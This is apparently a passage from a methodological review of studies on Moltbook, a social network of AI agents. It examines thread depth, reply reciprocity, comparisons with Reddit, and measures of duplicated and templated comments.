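This formula describes a single chain, which starts with one comment and ends when a comment gets no reply. A thread with several direct comments has several chances to get past depth 1. With five comments and a 9.6% chance for each, the probability that at least one gets a reply is 1 − 0.904⁵, or about 40%. The observed share of threads that get past depth 1 is about 38%, four times what the formula gives.

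At depth 3 the formula has a second error, in the opposite direction. It assumes that replies are as likely to be answered as direct comments, but replies on Moltbook got about one-nineteenth as many answers. Threads averaged only 0.007 comments at depth 3, so at most 0.7% of threads reached that depth, and fewer did if some had several such comments. The formula's estimate of 0.9% is therefore too high. Eziz reports the same problem with his fitted model, which predicts 1.09% for depth 3 or beyond, compared with the 0.13% he observed.

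### Authors who stay away and agents who comment again

An agent has reason to return to its own post, since the comments are addressed to it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the post's author never commented in 91.4% of the Moltbook threads that had comments. Earlier research they cite found that Reddit authors take part in roughly 30–40% of their own threads. The true Moltbook figure is probably somewhat below 91.4%, because their crawler sometimes missed nested comments, and an author's reply to a commenter is a nested comment.

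Zerhoudi and colleagues call a thread "parasitic" if one agent other than the thread's author wrote more than half of its comments, and 39.5% of threads meet that test. The label is misleading because a thread with a single comment from another agent qualifies. Their count of monologues is more informative. They found 58,747 cases in which an agent wrote at least five comments in another agent's thread, roughly one for every nine threads with comments. Thread authors did the same in their own threads only 4,954 times. *Interaction Theater* reports an extreme case in which one agent commented 1,002 times on the same post.

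Eziz measures repeat participation with a re-entry rate, the share of a thread's comments written by agents that had already commented in it. In the longer version of the board-game thread, B, C, D and E comment on A's post, A replies to B, and then B, C and D each comment once more. Three of the eight comments come from agents that had commented before, so the re-entry rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. A's reply isn't a re-entry because A had written the post but no earlier comment. Across Moltbook threads, the mean rate was 19.5% and the median 16.7%.

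A thread can have a high re-entry rate without any conversation. If it consists of five comments by one agent, all addressed to the post itself, the rate is 80% even though no comment has been answered. Eziz's averages suggest that such repetition was common. The average thread had 6.43 comments from 4.57 different agents, so about 1.86 comments came from agents that had already commented. About 0.86 comments per thread were nested. Even if every nested comment came from a returning agent, more than half of the repeat comments must have been addressed directly to the post.

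The repeat comments also came quickly. The median thread in Eziz's data lasted about two and a half minutes, and the longest less than 21 hours. De Marzo and colleagues took posts from the 15th of each month from February to August and followed each for 30 days. Most stopped receiving comments within a few hours and a few remained active for days, with little difference between the seven months. Most threads are therefore too short for agents to meet in them again the next day, although the same agents could still meet under other posts.

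### Comparison with Reddit

Shallow threads are common on human forums too, so these figures mean little without a comparison. Eziz applied the same measures to 1,772 posts and 9,878 comments collected between 31 January and 4 February 2026 from six subreddits: r/programming, r/learnprogramming, r/Python, r/datascience, r/MachineLearning and r/artificial.

| Measure | Moltbook | Six subreddits |
|---|---|---|
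| Comments with a reply | 9.6% | 36.2% |
| Mean maximum depth of threads with comments | 1.38 | 2.17 |
| Median wait for a reply | 4.55 seconds | 39 minutes |
| 90% of replies came within | 50 seconds | 9.4 hours |

Moltbook and Reddit differ much less in the share of posts that get any comment. In the Reddit sample, 1,104 posts (62%) had at least one comment, and *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* found almost the same share, 61.3%, for Moltbook posts in ordinary language. Agents are about as likely as these Reddit users to respond to a post, but far less likely to respond to one another's comments.

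Which site has the higher reply rate depends on how long one waits. About 9.1% of Moltbook comments had a reply after 132 seconds, but only 3.6% of Reddit comments had one after 200 seconds. A study with a three-minute limit would therefore have made agents look more responsive than people. Reddit overtook Moltbook well before 39 minutes, by which time about 18% of Reddit comments had a reply. Because Reddit replies are slow, some must have arrived after the five days of data ended, so Reddit's measured reply rate of 36.2% is probably an underestimate.

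The six subreddits are a narrow sample of human discussion, since all deal with programming, data or AI. r/learnprogramming exists largely for questions and answers, which lead to follow-up replies. The Moltbook figure comes mostly from m/general and similar communities. Comparing only technical communities would widen the gap, because only 1.72% of comments in Moltbook's Builder/Technical submolts got a reply. But a large subreddit for jokes or breaking news, where thousands of people react to the same post, might look more like Moltbook than r/Python does.

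Eziz tried to make the comparison fairer by matching Moltbook and Reddit threads on topic, hour of posting and number of comments in the first 30 minutes. He found only 813 pairs, which covered 2.3% of his Moltbook threads. Within the pairs, the Moltbook thread was on average 1.19 levels shallower and had 7.7 fewer comments. Matching on early comments makes part of this difference almost inevitable, because most Moltbook threads end within 30 minutes while Reddit threads keep growing. The matched Moltbook threads contained only 22 comments with a reply, which Eziz considers too few for a reliable comparison of reply times.

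Eziz also had to discard 1,570 Reddit comments, about 14% of those collected, because their records did not identify the post they belonged to. Holtz cites an earlier study that found deeper human threads than Eziz's sample did, with Reddit threads commonly reaching depth 10 or more once a conversation developed. The six subreddits are good evidence that people in technical forums reply to comments more often than agents on Moltbook did in early February, but they do not show that the fourfold difference holds for people and agents in general.

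## Measuring reciprocity

Few comments on Moltbook get a reply, but the replies could still go back and forth between the same agents. Studies test this by measuring reciprocity. Holtz reports 19.7%, Zhang and colleagues 4.1%, Zerhoudi and colleagues 3.3% and Eziz 1.0%. Part of the difference disappears when all four figures use the same definition. Much of the rest probably comes from what each crawl saved and how fast the site was growing.

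### Shares of arrows and shares of pairs

Edge reciprocity is the share of arrows in the reply graph that have an arrow running the other way. *Patterns of link reciprocity in directed networks* describes this as the conventional definition. *A Scalable Null Model for Directed Graphs Matching All Degree Distributions* (2012) interprets it as the chance that a randomly chosen arrow has a return arrow. Hou and Ji write edge reciprocity as Σ*a*ᵢⱼ*a*ⱼᵢ / Σ*a*ᵢⱼ, where *a*ᵢⱼ is 1 if agent *i* has replied to agent *j* and 0 otherwise. Pair reciprocity is the share of pairs with any contact in which each agent has replied to the other.

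In the first board-game thread, B, C, D and E commented on A's post and A replied to B. Two of the five arrows run between A and B, so edge reciprocity is 2/5, or 40%. Only one of the four pairs that interacted, A–B, is mutual, so pair reciprocity is 1/4, or 25%.

The two measures differ because a mutual pair has two arrows and a one-way pair has one. With *M* mutual pairs and *W* one-way pairs:

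edge reciprocity = 2*M* / (2*M* + *W*)

pair reciprocity = *M* / (*M* + *W*)

If *p* is the pair reciprocity, the edge reciprocity is 2*p* / (1 + *p*). Conversely, an edge reciprocity of *r* gives a pair reciprocity of *r* / (2 − *r*). When both are low, the edge reciprocity is nearly double the pair reciprocity.

Holtz's graph has 70,145 arrows joining 63,246 pairs. The 6,899 extra arrows must be return arrows, so 6,899 pairs (10.9%) are mutual, and their 13,798 arrows make up 19.7% of all arrows. Eziz counts pairs and found that 1,621 of 162,430 (1.0%) were mutual. The arrows in those pairs make up about 2.0% of all arrows.

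The other two papers are less clear. Zhang and colleagues write that 4.1% of 148,273 "unique interaction pairs" are reciprocal, which would mean about 6,100 mutual pairs, but their appendix lists 3,083 mutual and 142,899 one-way pairs. By those counts, 4.1% of arrows are reciprocated and 2.1% of pairs are mutual, so the published figure must be a share of arrows. The counts also imply 149,065 arrows, 792 more than the published 148,273, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

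Zerhoudi and colleagues report a reciprocity of 3.3%, based on 18,855 out of 1,151,825 "unique directed pairs", but that division gives 1.6%. The 3.3% fits if 18,855 is the number of mutual pairs and each is counted twice, once in each direction, since 37,710 of 1,151,825 is 3.3%. On that reading, 1.7% of connected pairs are mutual when each pair is counted once.

*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a fifth figure, a reciprocity of 12.9% for 22,021 agents and 209,504 arrows up to 4 February. The paper doesn't define reciprocity, but it used NetworkX, whose standard function gives the share of arrows that are reciprocated. The equivalent share of pairs is 6.9%.

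| Source | Window in 2026 | Published figure | Edge reciprocity | Pair reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 19.7% | 19.7% | 10.9% |
| Li and colleagues | to 4 February | 12.9% | 12.9% | 6.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 28 January–5 February | 4.1% | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| Eziz (within threads) | 28 January–4 February | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | 3.3% | 3.3% | 1.7% |

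The highest published reciprocity figure is about 20 times the lowest, but the ratio falls to 10 or 11 when the figures are converted to a common measure.

### Same thread or anywhere on the site

In Holtz's graph, a reply counts as returned if the other agent has replied anywhere on Moltbook. Eziz requires both replies to be in the same thread. Suppose four agents write seven comments under three posts:

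| Thread | Comments | Pairs in contact | Mutual within the thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's post | B, C and D comment; A replies to B | A–B, A–C, A–D | A–B |
| B's post | C comments | B–C | none |
| C's post | A and B comment | A–C, B–C | none |

Eziz's rule gives six pairs, of which one is mutual (17%). Counting across the whole site gives four pairs, of which three are mutual (75%). The results differ because A and C commented on each other's posts in separate threads, as did B and C. Eziz's rule therefore counts each of these two pairs as one-way twice, once in each thread.

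Eziz's totals suggest that such double counting is common in his data. His 34,730 threads averaged 4.57 different commenters each, or about 158,700 combinations of commenter and thread. Nearly every combination pairs the commenter with the post's author, which accounts for most of his 162,430 pairs. Zhang and colleagues used the same archive with 55% more comments but found only about 146,000 pairs, because they counted each pair once.

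Their pair reciprocity is 2.1%, compared with Eziz's 1.0%. The thread rule can therefore explain roughly a twofold difference, though some of that may be due to the extra day of data. It can't explain why Holtz found 10.9%.

### Crawl coverage, growth and silent accounts

Edge reciprocity is three times as high in Li and colleagues' data as in Zhang and colleagues', though Li and colleagues' data end only one day earlier. The most likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues' data are missing comments. Their data come from the Observatory Archive, whose collector didn't fetch comments regularly until 2 February. In those data, 55.1% of posts have no comments, while the median post in Li and colleagues' data has two. Li and colleagues also have about 60,000 more arrows, even though their data cover a shorter period and exclude non-English posts. Losing threads makes mutual pairs look one-way,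 as in the earlier example of a crawl that saved a quarter of threads.

Missing nested comments probably also lower Zerhoudi and colleagues' figure. Of the five, Holtz's data are probably the most complete, but they cover only three and a half days, when the site was very small.

Growth can lower reciprocity even if no agent changes its behavior. On the imaginary site where 1,000 agents each comment on one randomly chosen agent's post every day, about 1.5% of pairs in contact were mutual after 30 days. With 10,000 agents doing the same thing, the figure would be about 0.15%, because each agent would be ten times less likely to pick any particular agent. Real agents don't choose at random, but they too had many more posts to choose from in February than in January. A longer window tends to raise reciprocity, because it gives agents more time to return a reply.

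Many one-way arrows point to accounts that rarely reply to anyone. In Holtz's graph, agents had received replies from a median of 6 agents but had replied to a median of 1. An agent with both values could return at most one of its six incoming arrows. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the median number of agents replied to is zero, so at least half of the agents had never replied to anyone, and every arrow pointing to them is one-way.

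A few very active commenters create a large share of these arrows. The ten most active agents in Zhang and colleagues' data wrote about 165,000 comments, or 48% of the total. An agent that comments under thousands of posts by accounts that never comment can lower reciprocity for the whole site, even if the other agents answer one another regularly. Low reciprocity is therefore weak evidence that agents ignore their partners, since much of it may come from accounts that only post.

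Self-replies can distort the figure too. *Patterns of link reciprocity in directed networks* warns that the usual definition gives inconsistent results if the total includes arrows from an agent to itself. Suppose 4 of 100 arrows between different agents have a return arrow, and four agents also reply to themselves. If a program counts each self-reply as its own return arrow, reciprocity rises from 4% to 7.7% (8 of 104). Eziz and Hou and Ji remove self-replies.

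Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they did. Their 792 surplus arrows could come from counting self-replies as mutual pairs, because each would then count as two arrows instead of one. If so, their true edge reciprocity would be about 3.1%. This is only a guess, and it fits poorly with the 1,183 self-replying agents they report elsewhere.

There is little evidence from after March. In *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026) studied 3,050 posts and 5,839 comments. They don't date the sample, but they wrote the paper after Meta had bought the site. They count strongly connected components but give no reciprocity figure. A strongly connected component is a group in which one can follow arrows from any agent to any other. Two agents that have replied to each other are always in the same component.

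Ting and colleagues found 366 of these components. The average degree and density they report imply a graph of about 380 agents, so almost every agent was in a component by itself. At most about 28 agents could have been in a mutual pair, or about 60 allowing for rounding in the published density. Replies in both directions were therefore rare in this sample too, although a sample this small will miss many return replies.

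### Comparison with chance

Some arrows will have a return arrow by chance, but even the low reciprocity figures are far above what chance would produce. If Holtz's 70,145 arrows ran between randomly chosen agents, the probability that an arrow had a return arrow would equal the graph's density, the share of all possible arrows that exist. The density is 0.0020, so edge reciprocity would be about 0.2%, which is about 70 mutual pairs. Holtz found 6,899. Li and colleagues' 12.9% is about 300 times the density of their graph.

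The benchmark is too low, though, because it assumes that all agents are equally active. Li and colleagues' most influential agent, eudaemon_0, replied to 2,368 agents and received replies from 1,244. Another agent, Dominus, replied to 484 and received replies from 681. If all arrows were equally likely, the chance of arrows both ways between these two would be about one in five million. But eudaemon_0 has so many outgoing arrows, and Dominus so many incoming ones, that a random assignment preserving those totals would place an expected 2,368 × 681 / 209,504 = 7.7 arrows from the first to the second. The same calculation gives 2.9 in the other direction. Only one arrow can exist each way, so expected counts this high mean that the two agents would usually form a mutual pair by chance.

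Hou and Ji use a null model that allows for this. They pick two arrows at random, say A → B and C → D, and swap their targets to give A → D and C → B. Each agent still sends and receives as many arrows as before, but after enough swaps, little else of the original network remains. They repeat this to make a set of random networks, then calculate how many standard deviations the real network is from their average. If the random networks average 150 examples of some pattern, with a standard deviation of 10, a real count of 100 has a score of −5. They don't report how many swaps or random networks they used. Too few swaps would leave the random networks resembling the real one.

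Hou and Ji report "suppressed reciprocity" but give no overall reciprocity figure in the text. Their evidence comes from the patterns of links among groups of three agents. Each trio can be unconnected, joined in a chain or star, or joined in a triangle, with some links running both ways. They found more unconnected trios than in the random networks and fewer of nearly every other kind, including those with mutual links. To save computing time, they counted trios only in a random sample of 5,000 of the 17,417 agents.

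This result is hard to reconcile with the method. In a sample of 5,000 agents, each arrow belongs to 4,998 trios, one for every possible third agent. Swapping arrows within the sample doesn't change the number of arrows. So if the real sample has fewer connected trios than the random ones, those trios must contain more arrows on average, and at least one pattern with two or more arrows must be unusually common. Yet Hou and Ji list chains, stars, triangles and mutual patterns among the unusually rare patterns. "Nearly all" allows for an exception, but they don't say which pattern it is.

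Sampling may be the cause. Hou and Ji don't say whether they scrambled the sample itself or scrambled the whole network and then sampled it. If they scrambled the whole network first, the samples can contain different numbers of arrows. Each agent has only a 29% chance of being in a sample, and a few very active agents account for a large share of the arrows. A real sample that happened to miss some of those agents would have too few of almost every connected pattern. The three-agent results are therefore weak evidence that agents return replies less often than chance would predict.

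Hou and Ji also found that clustering, the tendency of an agent's contacts to be in contact with each other, was much higher than in the random networks. This seems to conflict with the shortage of triangles in the sample, but the clustering result deserves more weight because it is based on all 17,417 agents. High clustering is also compatible with low reciprocity.

Suppose two agents, X and Y, have replied to each other and have both commented on posts by the same 1,000 agents, none of which reply. Each of the 1,000 has two contacts, X and Y, who are also in contact with each other. One common measure of clustering, the average of each agent's own clustering, is therefore almost 100%. But edge reciprocity is only 2 out of 2,002, or 0.1%. High clustering here shows only that the same two agents commented on everyone's posts.

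Another common measure is a single ratio for the whole network, the share of cases in which two contacts of the same agent are also in contact with each other. It is only 0.3% for the same example. For Moltbook, Holtz reports an average of 0.470 and a ratio of 0.043. Agents with few contacts dominate the average, while the most active agents dominate the ratio. Hou and Ji's formula is the ratio. They say that Moltbook's clustering exceeds that of nearly all the human networks they compare it with, but they took the human figures from other studies and don't say which measure those studies used.

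A direct test would compare the total number of mutual pairs on Moltbook with the number in networks scrambled as Hou and Ji describe. A second test could use the kind of null model in *A Scalable Null Model for Directed Graphs Matching All Degree Distributions*, which also preserves the number of mutual pairs each agent belongs to. That would show whether the three-agent patterns are unusual in themselves or follow from the number of mutual pairs.

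*Excess reciprocity distorts reputation in online social networks* (2016) compared three human networks, including the technology forum Slashdot, with randomly rewired versions that kept each user's reputation. In all three, users returned positive links much more often than expected by chance. Slashdot was the only one where users also returned negative links more often than both of the paper's null models predicted.

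### Human figures for comparison

The human reciprocity ranges cited below are poor benchmarks for replies. Moltbook papers usually describe their reciprocity figures as low compared with people's. Zerhoudi and colleagues compare their 3.3% with 22–60% on human platforms, and Holtz compares his 19.7% with 30–70% on some human networks.

The 22% comes from Kwak and colleagues' 2010 study of Twitter, and Zerhoudi and colleagues describe it as a figure for followers. Following someone takes one click and lasts until the user cancels it, whereas replying requires seeing a particular message and writing something. Researchers studying Chirper also measure mutual following, so their figures aren't directly comparable with Moltbook's either.

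These papers also don't make clear whether the Twitter figure is a share of edges or of pairs. *A Scalable Null Model for Directed Graphs Matching All Degree Distributions* gives 22.1% as a share of edges, while Zerhoudi and colleagues refer to "reciprocal follower relationships", which could mean pairs. If it is a share of edges, the equivalent for pairs is 12.4%, not much more than Holtz's 10.9%. If it is a share of pairs, the equivalent for edges is 36.2%, nearly twice his 19.7%. Whether early Moltbook's reciprocity was close to Twitter's therefore depends partly on which definition was used, which the comparison doesn't specify.

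Holtz credits the 30–70% range to a 2014 article by Gong and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues cite an article with the same title, journal and article number but credit it to Zhu and colleagues, so at least one attribution is wrong. The title, "Influence of reciprocal links in social networks", refers to links rather than replies, and Holtz doesn't say what kind of link the range describes.

Zerhoudi and colleagues' higher range, 30–60%, is more relevant because they call it "interaction reciprocity". They credit it to a 2018 paper by Kumar and colleagues, but apply it to Reddit in one passage and to human online communities in general in another. They don't say whether it counts arrows or pairs, or what period it covers.

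A fair comparison would need a human reply graph built by the same rules, from a site with a similar number of active accounts over the same number of days. The graph would also need similar coverage of comments, because Zhang and colleagues' figure is so far from Li and colleagues'. People may well return replies more often than Moltbook's agents do, since they replied to comments more often in Eziz's six subreddits, but we can't tell from the published ranges how large the difference is.

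### Repeated exchange between the same agents

A mutual pair may have had very little contact. If B comments on A's post, A thanks B and they never interact again, the reply graph shows arrows in both directions, just as it would if they had talked every day for a month. Two programs that comment on every new post will become a mutual pair once each has posted something, even if neither responds to what the other wrote.

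Eziz comes closest to measuring sustained exchange. He measures the length of each alternating exchange between two agents within a thread. The median is two messages, one from each agent, and the mean is 2.09. Since a reciprocal exchange needs at least two messages, no more than about 9% can have gone on to a third. The measure covers only single threads, so it would miss two agents that regularly met under new posts.

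The average number of interactions per pair doesn't show whether most pairs interact repeatedly or whether contact runs both ways. Zhang and colleagues report 340,381 interactions among their 148,273 pairs, or 2.30 each, and Li and colleagues' totals give a similar average of 2.14 per arrow. But an average of 2.30 can arise if 99 pairs have one interaction each and the hundredth has 131. Repeated contact may also run in only one direction. Zhang and colleagues plotted the 30 Moltbook pairs with the most interactions, and in most of them one agent repeatedly commented on the other's content without an answer.

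Zerhoudi and colleagues' counts allow for slightly more repeated exchange. Authors commented in 44,653 of their own threads, but the site had only 18,855 mutual pairs. An author who answers someone who has commented directly on the post forms a mutual pair with that person, so if authors had answered a new partner in each of those threads, there would be at least 44,653 pairs. Some authors may have answered the same partners in several threads, which would be a sign of lasting contact, but others may have just added comments to their own posts, and the totals can't distinguish the two.

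Lasting contact also requires both agents to stay active, and most did not do so for long. Of the 53,809 agents with at least five posts or comments in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 92.7% did nothing in the last two days of the 40-day crawl. If agents dropped out independently, both agents would still be active in only about 0.5% of pairs. The share is probably higher for mutual pairs, since active agents are more likely to form them, and some agents counted as inactive may have returned later.

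A better measure would be the share of pairs that exchanged replies in one week and did so again the next week, in a different thread. Including only pairs in which both agents were still active the next week would distinguish agents that stopped talking to each other from agents that had left Moltbook.

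## Measuring duplicated and templated text

A reply graph represents a considered answer and a copied advertisement in the same way, so researchers also measure how much of the text on Moltbook is copied. Their figures for the first two weeks range from about 16% of posts to about half of all comments, though a few accounts may have posted most of the copied comments.

### Finding exact and near copies

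The first step is to normalize the text by removing differences that don't matter, such as capitalization or extra spaces. A program then computes a short code, called a hash, from the whole text of each message. Identical messages always have the same hash and different messages almost never do, so repeated hashes reveal the exact duplicates. Comparing every pair of messages directly would take much longer, since the 128,906 posts and comments in Holtz's data form about 8.3 billion pairs.

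Holtz hashed the full text of each message. Brach and colleagues hashed only the first 200 characters of each post, which also catches copies that differ near the end, such as an advertisement with a new wallet address. But this method also matches posts that share a long opening and are otherwise different.

The share of duplicates also depends on whether the first copy counts as a duplicate. Suppose that ten messages include one text four times and six other texts once each. The share is 40% if all copies count and 30% if the first is excluded. The gap is widest when texts appear just twice. Five texts posted twice each give 100% if all copies count and 50% if the first is excluded. Counting all copies measures the share of messages whose text also appears elsewhere on the site, while excluding the first measures the share that deleting the repeats would remove. Neither Holtz nor Zhang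 and colleagues say which rule they used.

A hash misses any copy with even one changed word. Jaccard similarity can find these near-duplicates by comparing the sets of words in two messages, *A* and *B*:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = number of words in both / number of words in either

"Great point about memory, thanks for sharing" and "Great point about chess, thanks for sharing" share six of their eight distinct words, so their Jaccard similarity is 6/8, or 0.75, but their hashes would be completely different.

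Embeddings are better than word matching at finding paraphrases that share no words with the original. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text. It can be pictured as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where the arrows for texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. Similarity is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Posts that two agents write independently about chess will also score fairly high, so similar embeddings are weaker evidence of copying than shared wording.

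### How much of the text is copied

| Source | Window in 2026 | Messages | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | posts and comments | 34.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 28 January–5 February | comments | 51.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 28 January–5 February | posts | 20.6% |
| Brach and colleagues | 27 January–7 February | posts | about 16% |

Holtz's figure combines posts and comments. Combining Zhang and colleagues' figures in the same way gives 42.5%, so the two studies differ by less than the gap between 34.1% and 51.2%. Brach and colleagues counted posts with identical embeddings, which should nearly always have identical text.

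Posts probably became much more repetitive just after these windows closed. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* reports that 356,484 of the 371,221 posts on 9 February (96%) were token transactions. Minting posts that name different tokens or amounts have different hashes, so the paper identified them with a filter for their fixed format. By March, agents were publishing token posts and ordinary posts at similar rates.

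#### The main templates

Holtz lists the seven messages with the most copies in his data.

| Template | Copies | Share of all messages |
|---|---|---|
| A complaint about "drowning in text" | 2,623 | 2.0% |
| An advertisement for a Trump-themed cryptocurrency | 2,050 | 1.6% |
| A comment beginning "this hits different" | 1,557 | 1.2% |
| A money-making offer that mentions the owner's wallet | 1,521 | 1.2% |
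| Another version of the Trump advertisement | 715 | 0.6% |
| A comment beginning "interesting question" | 625 | 0.5% |
| A call to join a computer-based screening challenge | 548 | 0.4% |

He writes that these seven templates make up 16.1% of all messages, but in the 12 February 2026 version of his paper, their counts add up to 9,639 of 128,906 messages, or 7.5%. Reaching 16.1% would take about 11,100 more messages. That would require at least 21 more templates, since the seventh has only 548 copies.

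By Holtz's counts, the seven "viral" templates account for only about 22% of the duplicates, although he says that a small number of such templates drive the duplication. No other text can have more than 548 copies, so the remaining 34,000 or so duplicates must come from at least 60 more texts, and probably many more.

Some repetition also occurs inside messages, where hashing can't detect it. Holtz found one short phrase repeated in a loop, which accounts for about 81,000 two-word sequences in his data. A few very long comments could contain all of them. He can't tell whether such loops are deliberate spam or the output of a language model that got stuck.

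#### Near-duplicates

Holtz looked for near-duplicates by comparing sampled pairs of unique messages. The pairs had a mean Jaccard similarity of 0.041, and only 0.20% scored above 0.5. He concludes that agents copy templates verbatim and rarely adapt them.

The figures don't support that conclusion, because two messages picked at random will rarely come from the same template even if most messages are templated. Holtz's data contain about 85,000 unique messages. If every one belonged to a family of 100 close variants, each would closely match 99 others, or 0.12% of the total, which is lower than the 0.20% of sampled pairs that Holtz found to match. The 0.20% could also come from a single family of about 3,800 messages, with no near-duplicates elsewhere. The share of unique messages that have at least one close match would distinguish between these cases.

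Some templates in Holtz's list vary. The Trump advertisement is the most common template, with 2,765 copies across two versions. Holtz also counts its opening words about 3,600 times, so there may be more versions. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* similarly describes agents reusing and transforming one another's text, which a count of exact duplicates would largely miss.

Threads can also become repetitive without any copying. *Interaction Theater* measured the share of words in each comment that were new to the thread, using 20,000 posts with at least five comments. In the 15th comment, 32.3% of the words were new, and in the 30th, 9.7%. The paper infers that about two-thirds of the 15th comment's content has already been said. That goes too far, because the share of new words falls in any discussion as common words such as "the" and "agent" recur. Showing that Moltbook is unusually repetitive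 would require evidence that the share falls more slowly in human threads, or in artificial threads made by mixing comments from different posts.

### Copies per agent

A few very active agents can produce a large share of the duplicates, so a high duplicate rate does not show that most agents copy. In Zhang and colleagues' data, about 177,000 of 345,580 comments (51.2%) are duplicates, and the ten most active agents wrote 164,648 comments. The duplicate rate among everyone else's comments could be as low as about 7% if those ten posted only duplicates, or over 90% if they wrote mostly original comments.

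A single account can contribute many of the duplicates. The most copied comment, a contemplative text associated with an agent called botcrong, appears 10,637 times and makes up 3.1% of all comments. Botcrong wrote 15,515 comments altogether, so if all the copies are its own, this text accounts for more than two-thirds of its output. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* found a similar concentration over a longer period. Up to 29 March, 0.16% of posts received 52.8% of all comments, and a handful of agents wrote most of the short, formulaic replies that dominate those threads.

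Two more measures would make the totals easier to interpret. The first is the median, across all agents, of the share of an agent's messages that are duplicates, so that botcrong counts no more than any other agent. The second is the number of agents that posted each text, which distinguishes one agent posting a text 1,000 times from 1,000 agents posting it once each. The latter could happen, for example, because a phrase spread or because the agents have a common owner.

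Zhang and colleagues provide part of the second count. They found 4,300 texts that appeared as posts under more than one name. These account for 20,211 posts in total, or 14.7% of all posts. Duplicates of any kind make up 20.6%, so at least 8,000 duplicate posts seem to repeat only what the same agent had already posted. Even when many agents post the same text, most of the copies can come from agents repeating themselves. For example, 136 names posted the same command for minting a token about 18 times each.

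*Interaction Theater* comes closer to the first count by measuring how much each agent's comments differ from one another. It uses a compression program, which shortens a text by storing repeated passages only once. If *C*(*x*) is the compressed size of comment *x*, and *xy* is the two comments joined together, the distance between them is:

[*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))] / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))

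The distance is close to 0 for two copies of a comment, because compressed together they take up hardly more space than one, and close to 1 for two unrelated comments. The paper averages the distance over 30 random pairs of comments by the same agent.

| Average distance between an agent's comments | Agents with at least 10 comments |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 3.6% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 29.0% |
| 0.8 or more | 67.5% |

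Only a small minority of agents post nearly the same comment each time. Together with the high share of duplicate comments, this suggests that a few prolific accounts write many of the copies. But the middle group may also include agents that repeat themselves a lot. If an agent uses one template for half its comments and writes the rest from scratch, about a quarter of its comment pairs will be identical, and its average distance will be roughly 0.7.

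The measure would also miss an agent that copies a different text from somebody else each time. It is unreliable for short texts too, which is the paper's own reason for not using compression to compare comments with posts. The median comment has only 22 tokens (words or pieces of words). The 67.5% is therefore better evidence that most agents don't keep posting the same text than that their comments differ much in substance.

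### Whether comments respond to their posts

A comment can be original and still have nothing to do with the post above it. Zerhoudi and colleagues tested for this by comparing the words in direct comments with those in the posts they answer. They report a Jaccard similarity of 0.69% in one passage and 3.2% in another. Both passages describe the same measure, and neither explains the difference. One calculation may have left out common words or covered a different set of comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that comments are generic and unrelated to the topics of the posts.

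#### Short comments and long posts

Jaccard similarity is a poor test of relevance because it is low whenever one text is much longer than the other. Take a comment with 20 different words under a post with 400. Even if all 20 words also appear in the post, the similarity is only 20/400, or 5%. If only five do, it is 5/415, or 1.2%. Dividing the five shared words by the comment's 20 gives 25%, which is a better guide to whether the comment responds to the post's content.

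Length differences of this size are normal on Moltbook. In Brach and colleagues' data, posts average 3,383 characters and comments 252. A few very long posts inflate the post average, but either of Zerhoudi and colleagues' figures could still come from comments that reuse a fair number of the post's words.

A relevant comment may also use none of the post's words. Under the post "Which board game do language models play worst?", an agent could answer, "Probably chess, because they lose track of the pieces." The post and comment share no words, so their Jaccard similarity is zero.

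#### Comparison with random posts

A similarity score is easier to interpret when compared with the score for unrelated texts. *Interaction Theater* took about 50,000 comments, removed common words and calculated each comment's Jaccard similarity to its own post. It then subtracted the comment's average similarity to ten random posts. A positive result means the comment is more similar to its own post than to the random posts, on average. The paper reports that 65% of comments shared no distinguishing vocabulary with their post, and 56% shared no content words with it.

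In the same comparison with embeddings, 29% of the comments that shared no content words with their post were still meaningfully closer to it than to random posts. These make up about 16% of the whole sample. The other 71%, or about 40% of the sample, had neither words in common with the post nor a clear similarity in meaning. The 40% figure is a better estimate of the share of irrelevant comments than 65%, though it depends on what counts as "meaningfully" closer. Some of the remaining 60% may also be irrelevant, since a single shared word excludes a comment from the 40%.

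*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* also used embeddings, but only for posts in ordinary language. The average cosine similarity was 0.182 between comments and the posts they appeared under, and 0.117 for random pairings, with 50,000 pairs each. The real pairs were more similar than the random ones at every comment depth and in all 15 of the most active submolts. The paper presents this as proof that agents read the posts they comment on.

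The average can't establish that most comments are closer to their posts than random comments are, because a minority could produce the whole difference. If 80% of comments were no closer to their posts than random ones, and the other 20% had an average similarity of 0.442, the overall average would be 0.182. The paper's *p*-value (below 10⁻³⁰⁰) rules out chance, but with 100,000 pairs even a slight difference would be statistically significant.

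The two papers are therefore compatible. Many comments on Moltbook could go under any post, but enough others respond to the post they appear under to raise the average. The low word overlap that Zerhoudi and colleagues found fits this explanation, but it would also fit a site where most comments were relevant, so it adds little evidence.

Relevance is harder to judge because agents often return to the same subjects. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) found that people's comments respond to specific cultural or personal situations, whereas agents often turn the same broad topics into discussions of AI identity or meaning. On a site where agents often write about themselves, a stock comment about identity will be fairly similar to thousands of posts, so it may look relevant to the post it replies to without responding to anything in it. Subtracting the comment's similarity to random posts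 removes some of this effect.

#### Judging the content directly

*Interaction Theater* also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read 2,000 comments with their posts. It classed 28.0% of the comments as spam, 22.2% as off-topic, 16.7% as self-promotion, 13.2% as substantive, 11.5% as on-topic and 8.2% as generic affirmation. These percentages don't represent Moltbook as a whole, because the researchers chose three-quarters of the comments for having zero or negative scores on the word-overlap test. Among the 500 comments with high scores, 42.6% were substantive. A second model judged 200 of the comment-post pairs and chose the same category for 66.5% of them, so the exact shares are uncertain.

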